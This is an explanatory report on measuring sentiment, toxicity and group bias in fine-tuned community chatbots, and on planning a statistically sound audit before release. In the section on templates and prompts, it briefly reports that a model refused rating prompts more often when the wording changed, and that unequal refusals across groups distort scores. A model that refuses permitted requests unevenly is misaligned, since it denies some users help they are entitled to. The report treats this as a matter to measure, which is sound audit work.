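| Clinical terms, such as "hearing loss" | -0.21 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Everyday terms, such as "deaf" | -0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Terms for people without a disability, such as "neurotypical" | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary adjectives, such as "tall" | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

VADER's scores differ by 0.28 between the clinical terms and the ordinary adjectives, even though the sentences differed only in the term used. This exceeds the ChristianChat model's gap of 0.236 between Christians and Muslims, one of the largest in the Dortmund experiment. VADER scored the clinical terms most negatively, probably because words such as "loss" and "depression" are negative in most other settings. Detoxify scored the everyday terms as most toxic. Some of those, such as "mentally handicapped", offend many people, so their higher scores may be partly justified.

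The bias-reduction data lowered Detoxify's scores for all four lists but did not narrow the gap between everyday disability terms and terms for people without a disability. Sentences with the everyday disability terms scored 0.17 higher in the original version and 0.19 higher in the newer one.

#### When one tool filters and grades

Developers have also used Perspective to remove toxic text before training. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this disproportionately removes African American English and writing by LGBTQ+ people, which leaves a model less able to understand them. If the developers then use Perspective to grade the model, they cannot see what the filter wrongly removed.

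The GPT-2 experiment by Gehman and colleagues has a version of this problem, because it used Perspective scores both to divide the web pages into toxic and non-toxic and to measure the toxicity of the trained models. The models' Perspective scores differed greatly, but it is less certain how much human raters' scores would differ.

### Stereotypes in friendly text

A reply full of stereotypes can still score well on both sentiment and toxicity. The Cryptocurrency model's average sentiment for women was 0.236, among the highest of any fine-tuned model. Because of that high score, Wald read and annotated all 50 of the model's replies to "What do you think about girls?"

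About a third of the replies mentioned girls' looks or bodies, often in words such as "hot" and "pretty" that a sentiment tool can score as positive. Other replies discussed whether girls were interested in cryptocurrency or capable of using it. Wald argues that even replies that defended girls' abilities were biased, because people would be unlikely to ask the same question about men.

That is plausible, but Wald did not annotate the model's replies about boys, so the exercise does not establish a gap between the groups. With 50 replies, the estimate of "a third" has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The replies came from one prompt, and only one person read them. They still show that a reply can be sexist and get a high sentiment score.

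Wald and Pfahler suggest measuring regard alongside sentiment. A regard classifier is trained on texts that people have rated for how favourably each text presents someone. In principle, it could distinguish the sympathetic sentence about poor people as victims of COVID-19 from the unsympathetic reply about stoning.

A regard classifier would still have two problems with forum replies. First, it can be unclear whom a score refers to. Some replies in the experiment mention several groups or a different group from the one in the prompt, and a single regard score for a sentence about the rich and the poor could describe either. Second, raters may disagree about what counts as favourable, such as whether calling girls "hot" is a compliment, and the classifier will reproduce the majority view. Wald and Pfahler did not use a regard classifier, so it is unknown whether one would have changed their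 results.

### Language models as judges

A researcher can instead give a language model a definition of toxicity and ask whether a text meets it. This requires no labelled training data, and changing the definition takes only a new prompt. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) tested several models this way in *Something Just Like TRuST*, using 982 texts that people had labelled for toxicity and target group.

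GPT-4o's answers matched the human labels for 75% of texts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's for 77%. RoBERTa, a much smaller classifier, reached 79% after fine-tuning on similar examples. Perspective reached 50%. Of the texts it flagged, 48% were toxic, compared with 47% of all the test texts, so its flags were almost uninformative here. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models may do better, though letting models reason before answering did not help in this test.

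Accuracy ranged from 41% to 100% across target groups. Some of that range is due to chance, since the test set has only nine texts about men and two about people in the "other gender" category, where most models did very well. Results for groups with more texts are more reliable, but even with 41 texts about Muslims, the margin of error for a model that is 75% accurate is about 13 percentage points.

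A more reliable finding is that the judges tended to be less accurate on the same groups. GPT-4o's and Claude's accuracies across groups had a rank correlation of 0.89. Agreement between two model judges is therefore weak evidence that either is right about a particular group, and averaging their scores may not remove a false gap between groups.

Atil and colleagues also found that accuracy was about 20% higher on texts written by GPT-3 than on texts written by people. Community models write like forum members, so their replies may be harder to score accurately, as human texts are. Kondapally and colleagues found that language models rate speakers of African American English less favourably, so using a model as the judge could bring that bias into the scores.

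### Disagreement between human raters

All of these tools depend on human judgements, either for training or to check their accuracy, and people often disagree about what is toxic. The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much the raters disagree and $D_e$ is how much they would disagree by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Atil and colleagues' six student raters, who went through three rounds of training, reached an alpha of 0.56 for toxicity. Earlier projects reported values between 0.46 and 0.64.

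About 48% of the texts were toxic, so two raters labelling at random would disagree about half the time. An alpha of 0.56 means that the raters actually disagreed 44% as often as that, or on about 22% of texts. The best classifier disagreed with the final labels on 21%. Some of the texts counted as its errors are therefore probably ones that people disagree about.

#### When disagreement follows group lines

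Random disagreement among raters mostly adds noise, but disagreement between groups of raters can create a gap between the toxicity scores of posts about different groups. Suppose that 80 landlords and 20 tenants rate two polite but contemptuous posts, one about each group. In each group, three quarters of raters call the post about their own group toxic, and a fifth call the other post toxic.

| Post about | Landlords who object | Tenants who object | Total out of 100 | Majority label |
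|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 16 | 15 | 31 | Not toxic |
| Landlords | 60 | 4 | 64 | Toxic |

If posts expressing contempt for landlords and for tenants are equally hostile, but most annotators label only those about landlords as toxic, a classifier trained on the majority labels would learn to flag only contempt for landlords. It would then underestimate toxicity toward tenants in the output of any model it scored.

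Raters' backgrounds and beliefs influence how they label borderline cases, according to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite. Sap and colleagues found that the instructions raters receive also influence how they label text in a dialect. Jigsaw did not document who labelled Perspective's training comments, so although researchers can measure Perspective's bias against a dialect, they cannot tell whether the bias came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments.

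VADER's scores also hide disagreement among raters. Its word list records how much the ten raters differed, but the software uses only the average, according to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*. If six raters give a word 2 and four give it -2, VADER scores it 0.4, which is mildly positive. If they split five to five, the average is zero and the word is dropped from the list. A word that one group uses with pride and another uses as an insult can therefore look harmless.

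### One standard or several

These disagreements raise the question of whether one definition of toxicity should apply to every community. The main argument for a common standard is that it makes results comparable. Wald and Pfahler could compare six communities because they used the same tools to score them all. If each forum's members had set their own standard, the WallStreetBets model might have scored as civil, since abuse is normal there. A common standard also prevents a hostile community from excusing what it writes about outsiders.

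The argument for using several standards is that the same words can have different effects in different contexts. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scores a text without information about the speaker or audience, so it flags reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate. They propose replacing it with several tools, each measuring a clearly defined kind of harm. Affected communities would help write the definitions, and the tools would preserve disagreement between groups of raters instead of averaging their ratings.

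Whether a score counts as an error depends largely on which community sets the standard. Forum members are the best judges of whether a remark among themselves is friendly banter, but they have no special authority on whether a remark about outsiders is demeaning. The people it describes may be better judges of that, and whether a remark demeans outsiders is usually the more important question for research on gaps between groups.

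Using separate standards for each target group, however, would make the scores hard to compare. If Muslims rated all the texts about Muslims and Christians rated all the texts about Christians, a gap in scores could mean either that one group was treated worse or that its members took offence more easily. Having both groups rate both sets of texts would keep the comparison fair. A gap that appears in both groups' ratings is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than one that depends on who rated the texts.

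Prompting a language model to apply a community's standard does not yet look like an easy substitute, because the best prompted model in the *VASTU* test did only slightly better than guessing.

### The closure of Perspective

Perspective is due to shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to a shift to new challenges and says the company will not help users move to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score new text or to check old scores by rescoring the same text.

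Old scores were already hard to reproduce, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users version numbers or a full record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version of Perspective. Around 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, which implies a drop from roughly 20,000 to 10,000. The later version also changed the order of 37 models in a widely used toxicity ranking.

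An update to the scoring tool could change the scores even though the text had not changed. A team that scored its base model before such an update and its fine-tuned model afterwards could easily have concluded that fine-tuning made the model less toxic. If the update affected some identity words more than others, it could also have changed the measured gap between groups. Scoring both models' texts on the same day would have avoided this error, but comparisons with figures from older papers would still have been unreliable.

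Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets to preserve some of the record. Researchers can run a new tool on the texts that are still available and compare its scores with Perspective's, but they cannot use the archive to find out how Perspective would have scored a new community model's output.

The Dortmund results do not depend on Perspective. Detoxify is open source and runs on researchers' own computers, so anyone with the generated texts and the right version can repeat the scoring. Switching to another company's online service could bring the old problem back. For instance, OpenAI's free moderation tool uses a single name for its latest model, and the model behind that name can change.

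## Auditing the text of a fine-tuned model

An audit of a community model measures how fine-tuning changed the model's text about particular groups, precisely enough to help decide whether to release the model. The team that deploys the model usually has to run the audit itself. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that researchers still know little about how development choices affect fairness in use, and that deployers should test rigorously because they are closer to the users.

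Suppose a property company fine-tunes a chatbot on posts from the imaginary landlords' forum and wants it to draft replies to tenants.

### The use and the groups at risk

Before testing, the company should write down what the model will do, whom it will describe and who will write to it. A standard test of attitudes to Christians and Muslims could miss the groups most at risk here, such as tenants who receive housing benefit or have young children. Choosing the groups in advance also stops the company from testing dozens of pairs of groups and reporting only the convenient results.

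The company should also set limits in advance for both the level of toxicity and the gap between groups, because a model whose text is equally abusive toward every group has no gap.

A prompt can name a group or merely suggest it, for example through the writer's name or dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different kinds of cue led to inconsistent conclusions, while results from different sources of the same kind of cue, such as three lists of names, had average correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 in two models. Adding a second list of names is therefore a weak check. A better check for the property company would be to add matched messages in two dialects and messages in which tenants mention their benefits.

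### Control models and repeated training

Comparing the community model with the base model shows the total effect of fine-tuning. To find out how much of that effect comes from the forum rather than from further training in general, the company also needs to fine-tune a control model from the same base model, using the same amount of neutral text in the same format. Posts and replies drawn at random from many forums would be suitable, even if some are impolite.

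The table gives invented toxicity scores for the three models.

| Model | Tenants | Landlords | Level | Group gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 | |
| Control | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.06 | +0.02 |
| Community | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.14 | +0.10 |

The general level of rudeness is 0.25 higher in the community model than in the base model. The control model shows almost half of that rise, so much of it comes from training on forum text of any kind. The gap in treatment widened by 0.10 in the community model but by only 0.02 in the control, so most of the widening comes from this particular forum.

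The company should train both the community model and the control several times with different random seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues trained their speech recognition model six times, the results for Black speakers varied 2.7 times as widely as one would expect from the margin of error of a single run.

The random seed used in training does not always have much effect on measured bias. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports that, on each of two datasets, the change in bias for each social group was nearly identical across three training runs. That study measured bias in a model's internal representations, not in its text, so an auditor can't assume that generated text would be as stable.

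A test that counts the possible groupings of the gaps needs at least four community models and four controls to meet the usual 5% standard. With three of each, there are 20 ways to divide the six gaps into two sets of three. If the forum had no effect, all the community models' gaps would still be larger, or all smaller, than the controls' in two of those 20 cases, or 10%. With four runs of each, the figure falls to two in 70, or 2.9%, and with five to two in 252, or 0.8%. Five runs of each allow for testing several pairs of groups.

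### Templates and prompts from real use

The results of template tests may not hold for the tasks people give a model. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared short tests with realistic tasks, looking for stereotypes about gender and jobs in seven chatbots. The short tests included sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", and the model had to choose whom "she" referred to. The realistic tasks were to write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English.

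Lum and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 2 on three measures of bias. In the short tests, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on all three measures. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three measures for each of three tasks), while a model picked at random would be the least biased in three on average.

Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so testing a model on bedtime stories can't replace testing it on letters to tenants. The study covers only older models and one kind of bias, and the researchers wrote the prompts for the realistic tasks instead of collecting them from users.

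Newer evidence suggests that the direction of a measured bias often stays the same when a test is reworded, but its size is less stable. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), differences between groups in models' internal representations remained but were about half as large after researchers paraphrased the templates in more natural language. For gender in one Qwen model, the effect size fell from 8.3 to 2.8. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five models that score replies for preference training. With a new template, one stereotype score changed sign in one model, from 0.234 to -1.926, but kept its sign in the other four.

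Wording can also change how often a model answers. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to rate places on subjects such as the intelligence of their inhabitants. Reversing the rating scale raised refusals on intelligence from 10% to 61%, although the bias in the remaining answers mostly persisted across rewordings. An audit should report refusals by group, since refusing to help one group more often is a form of unequal treatment. Unequal refusals can also distort average toxicity scores. If a model refuses the prompts most likely to produce abuse of one group but answers them for another, the averages describe different sets of prompts.

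The property company can make its tests both realistic and controlled by collecting real messages from tenants, removing private details and making several versions of each. One version might mention a salary and another housing benefit, with everything else unchanged. A smaller set of fixed templates is still useful for comparing results with those from later versions of the model and from published studies.

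If real messages are scarce, a language model can write more. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) presents a way to generate realistic questions that bring out bias. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, caution that generated test sets may lack the richness and unpredictability of natural text. They also warn that natural text can contain biases that are hard to separate from the model's. Changing one detail in a real message reduces that problem, because both versions share the rest of the text.

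Testing single messages can miss bias that develops during a conversation. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) had two copies of the same model discuss questions, one of them with an assigned identity. The researchers measured how firmly each copy kept to its position and how readily it accepted the other's. Over 8 million conversations, these behaviours gave consistent signals across three fairness benchmarks. A test like this would be a useful addition to the audit of a chatbot that will negotiate with tenants over several messages.

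### How many prompts and replies

A small audit can easily miss a gap that matters. The number of replies it needs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting ($\delta$), the standard deviation of the scores ($\sigma$), the accepted risk of a false alarm and the desired chance of detecting a real gap, which is called power. If all replies are independent, the number needed for each group is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}$$

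For a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Suppose that the company wants to detect a sentiment gap of 0.05 and that the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Then

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

Replies to the same prompt are rarely independent, so with $K$ replies per prompt, the total number of replies must be multiplied by the design effect, $1 + \rho(K-1)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. The next table uses $\rho = 0.05$ and rounds the number of prompts up.

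| Replies per prompt | Replies needed per group | Prompts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 5 | 1,884 | 377 |
| 20 | 3,061 | 154 |
| 50 | 5,416 | 109 |
| 200 | 17,189 | 86 |
| Unlimited | | 79 |

The audit needs about 5,400 replies per group with 50 replies per prompt, but only about 1,900 with five replies to each of 377 prompts.

The gap's uncertainty comes from variation between prompts and variation between replies to the same prompt, a distinction Miller draws. Extra replies reduce only the second. In this example, even unlimited replies to fewer than 79 prompts would not give 80% power, because the prompts would be too small a sample of what users might write.

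Under the same assumptions, the Dortmund experiment, with about nine prompts for each religion and 50 replies to each prompt, had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.17. Unlimited replies would have lowered the detectable gap only to about 0.15. Both figures are approximate because the formula is unreliable for so few prompts.

Prompts are harder to produce than replies, so five to 20 replies per prompt is often a sensible compromise. Matching the prompts for the two groups also reduces the number needed. If the average scores for matched prompts have a correlation of 0.5, subtracting them pair by pair lowers that number from 377 to 338 with five replies per prompt, and from 109 to 70 with 50.

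Detecting a change in gap of 0.05 between two models takes about 3,140 independent replies per group from each model. This is twice as many as detecting a gap of 0.05 in one model, because the calculation involves four averages instead of two. Pairing the models' scores prompt by prompt can reduce the number of extra replies needed.

The standard deviation and the correlation are guesses until the company runs a pilot. If the correlation were 0.2, the audit would need 566 prompts with five replies each or 340 prompts with 50 replies each. A pilot of 50 prompts with ten replies each would give a rough estimate of both. The software library *evalci* includes a tool for planning sample sizes, but its standard formula is for proportions, such as the share of toxic replies, not for average sentiment.

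### Generating and scoring the replies

All the models should run under the same settings, including the maximum reply length, any standing instructions and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, limited replies from all 28 of their models to 50 tokens and set the temperature to 0. At that setting a model always picks the most likely next token, so repeating a prompt normally gives the same reply, and hostile replies that would appear one time in 20 at a higher temperature may never appear.

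Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. In an example with true-or-false questions, lowering it removes the variation between repeated answers to the same question but triples the smallest variance the test could achieve, because questions the model would sometimes get right become ones it always gets right or always gets wrong. The property company should test at the temperature it plans to use with tenants.

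Two scoring tools of different designs, such as a word list and a classifier, are less likely to share an error than two classifiers trained on the same comments. The company should keep a fixed copy of each tool and use both copies to score all the models' replies. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clear version numbers. If a language model does the scoring, they also recommend publishing its settings and instructions.

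Even a fixed tool can have undocumented limits. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, which its documentation did not mention. An insult at the end of a long letter would not have affected the score. Auditors can quickly test for this problem by adding an obvious insult to the end of some long, harmless replies.

#### Masking the names of groups

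Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names in their prompts with "Person", and the names of professions, religions and political ideologies with "XYZ", so that the names would not affect the scores. An auditor can mask names the same way throughout each reply and score it again. If a gap of 0.10 shrinks to 0.02 after masking, most of it probably came from the names.

Masking should leave slurs in the text, because removing them would hide real hostility. Some group terms have other meanings, so masking should replace "poor" in "poor people" but not in "poor service". Even after masking, a reply can reveal the group indirectly, and a classifier may score the placeholder "XYZ" oddly. The masked scores can therefore help check the original scores but should not replace them.

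#### Blind human reading

People should read a random sample of replies without knowing which model wrote them, because readers who expect the landlords' model to be hostile may find more hostility in its text. Group names can also be masked, but some readers should see the original replies too, since they may recognise a stereotype only when they know which group it is about.

A small sample can reveal serious scoring errors but cannot confirm that a small gap is real. Suppose readers rate replies on the tool's scale, and the difference between their ratings and the tool's has a standard deviation of 0.4. With 200 replies about each group, the difference in average scoring error between the groups has a margin of error of about 0.08. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 490 replies per group. If the company has time for only 100, it should look mainly for kinds of hostility that the tools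 miss, such as polite contempt.

### Reporting the results

The audit report should give the level, the group gap and the change in gap for the community model and the control, each with a margin of error that allows for variation between prompts and between training runs. Because an estimate from four or five runs is rough, the report should also list the gap from every run. Publishing the average score for each prompt would let others repeat the analysis.

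The company could test the procedure by treating "tenants" and "renters" as if they were different groups and calculating the gap between them. The two words mean nearly the same thing, so a large gap would suggest that the test is measuring wording or noise. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) used a related safeguard when testing 18 models that assess customer-service conversations. It measured how much the models' judgements varied at random, so that only larger differences would count as unfairness.

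*evalci* offers two corrections for multiple comparisons. Holm's method limits the risk of any false finding, which suits a public claim that data from a forum made a model hostile to a particular group. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of reported findings that are false, which suits an internal search for problems, where missing one may be worse than investigating a false alarm.

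Correcting for multiple comparisons also increases the sample an audit needs. With 16 pairs of groups, as in the Dortmund experiment, the strictest step of Holm's method requires a $z$ value of about 2.96 instead of 1.96. Detecting a gap of 0.05 then takes about 2,880 independent replies per group instead of 1,570. A company that can't afford enough replies to test every pair well would do better to test a few well-chosen pairs.

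### Auditing the dataset as well as the model

An auditor can also examine the training posts by counting those that mention each group, scoring them and reading a sample. This requires few resources, can be done before training and points to particular threads or authors. However, it does not reveal how the model will behave. The Dolly dataset would probably have passed such an audit, yet training on it made five of six chatbots more toxic. An audit of the new posts also cannot find a bias that the base model already had.

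An audit of the model covers the combined effect of the base model, the data and the training method, but only for the prompts that the auditor tried. A test with only standard English prompts, for instance, could easily miss hostility to dialect speakers. An audit that finds a gap also doesn't identify the posts responsible.

Reading a random sample of posts can miss tampering in a large dataset. If 200 of a dataset's 15,000 examples have been tampered with, a reader of 300 random examples would see four of them on average and would miss all 200 only about 2% of the time. If the dataset had two million examples, the same reader would almost certainly miss all 200. An auditor of a large forum should therefore search for posts that mention the groups at risk and read a sample of those.

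Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, argue that checking for bias should be a standard part of releasing datasets and models. They trained nine models from scratch, using three model designs and three datasets cut to 89 billion tokens each. They compared the sentiment of the models' text about groups of people with that of Wikipedia passages about the same groups. The choice of dataset affected the tone even though the datasets were the same size. Models trained on a medical dataset wrote more neutrally about ethnic groups, while those trained on one of the web datasets tended to write more positively.

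In the Wikipedia passages, 12.6% of the text about Hispanic and Latino Americans was negative, the highest share for any ethnic group. Most of the models generated less negative text about this group, whatever data they were trained on. Wikipedia was the baseline and not the training text, so this comparison does not show how closely the models' output matched their training data. Scoring the training text with the same tool would have helped to show this.

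### What developers' system cards cover

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. The bias and integrity section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). BBQ uses questions about people from different groups, often with too little information to answer, to test whether the model relies on a stereotype. Except where noted, Anthropic tested the final versions of its own models.

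OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests, based on conversations with users, of how often the model responds safely to difficult requests. The overall rate of safe replies doesn't measure differences between groups, because it could stay the same while replies to one group became colder. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* describes a separate OpenAI evaluation of political bias in GPT-5, which used 500 prompts.

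None of these published results can show the effect of a customer's fine-tuning, because the developers tested the models before the customer changed them. Fine-tuning can change toxicity rates considerably in small open models. Gemma 2 2B gave toxic replies to 1% of prompts about race and 1% of prompts about religion before Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned it on Dolly, and to 10% of each afterwards. In Llama 3.1 8B, the overall rate rose after fine-tuning, but the rate for prompts about religion fell from 9% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 prompts.

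A customer could run BBQ before and after fine-tuning to check whether the model had become more likely to choose stereotyped answers, but this would not detect whether it had begun to write curtly to tenants on benefits. Lum and colleagues also point out that few users would ask a model the kind of question in BBQ, such as whether an unspecified girl or boy is better at mathematics. A system card is useful for choosing a base model, but the customer has to test the fine-tuned model.

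### Deciding what to do

The company should decide how it will respond to each result before it sees any of them.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The gap widened much more than in the control, and the dataset audit found the likely posts | Filter or rebalance those posts, retrain and repeat the audit |
| The level rose about as much in the control, with little change in the gap | Retrain, adding safety training after the forum posts |
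| The base model already had most of the gap | Try another base model, since changing the forum data may not help |
| The gap appears only in some uses, or its cause is unclear | Restrict the model to uses that passed |
| Every level and gap is within the limits, including its margin of error | Release the model without changes |

The company needs stronger evidence to justify doing nothing than the absence of a significant gap, because a small test may miss a real gap if its margin of error is wide. With 1,570 independent replies per group and a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin is about 0.035. The measured gap would therefore have to be about 0.015 or less for the company to be confident that the true gap is smaller than 0.05.

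Retraining until one run passes is also unsafe. If the company trains ten models and releases the one with the smallest gap, that gap may be small only by chance on those prompts. The company should test the chosen model again on new prompts.

#### What filtering can cost

Removing abusive posts can also remove posts by the people the abuse targets. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) collected the filtering methods described in 55 technical reports on language models and tested their effects. The filters reduced harmful content but made vulnerable groups even more under-represented in the data.

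Suppose tenants wrote 1,000 of the posts on the landlords' forum and landlords wrote 10,000, and 5% of each group's posts are abusive. A filter catches 80% of the abusive posts. It also wrongly removes 5% of the landlords' harmless posts and 20% of the tenants', because tenants more often quote insults they have received. The filter deletes 230 of the tenants' posts, 190 of them harmless. The tenants' share of the dataset falls from 9.1% to 7.8%, and the deleted posts include many of their complaints about abuse.

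The company can check for this by reading a sample of the deleted posts from each group and comparing the share that was harmless in each. It should also use different tools for filtering and auditing, so the audit does not repeat the filter's mistakes.

Instead of deleting posts one by one, the company could limit the number of posts from each author, which avoids judging anyone's vocabulary, or add posts written by tenants, which could give the model other things to associate with them. Either change would require retraining the model on the new dataset, which can alter it in unintended ways, so the company would then need to repeat the audit.
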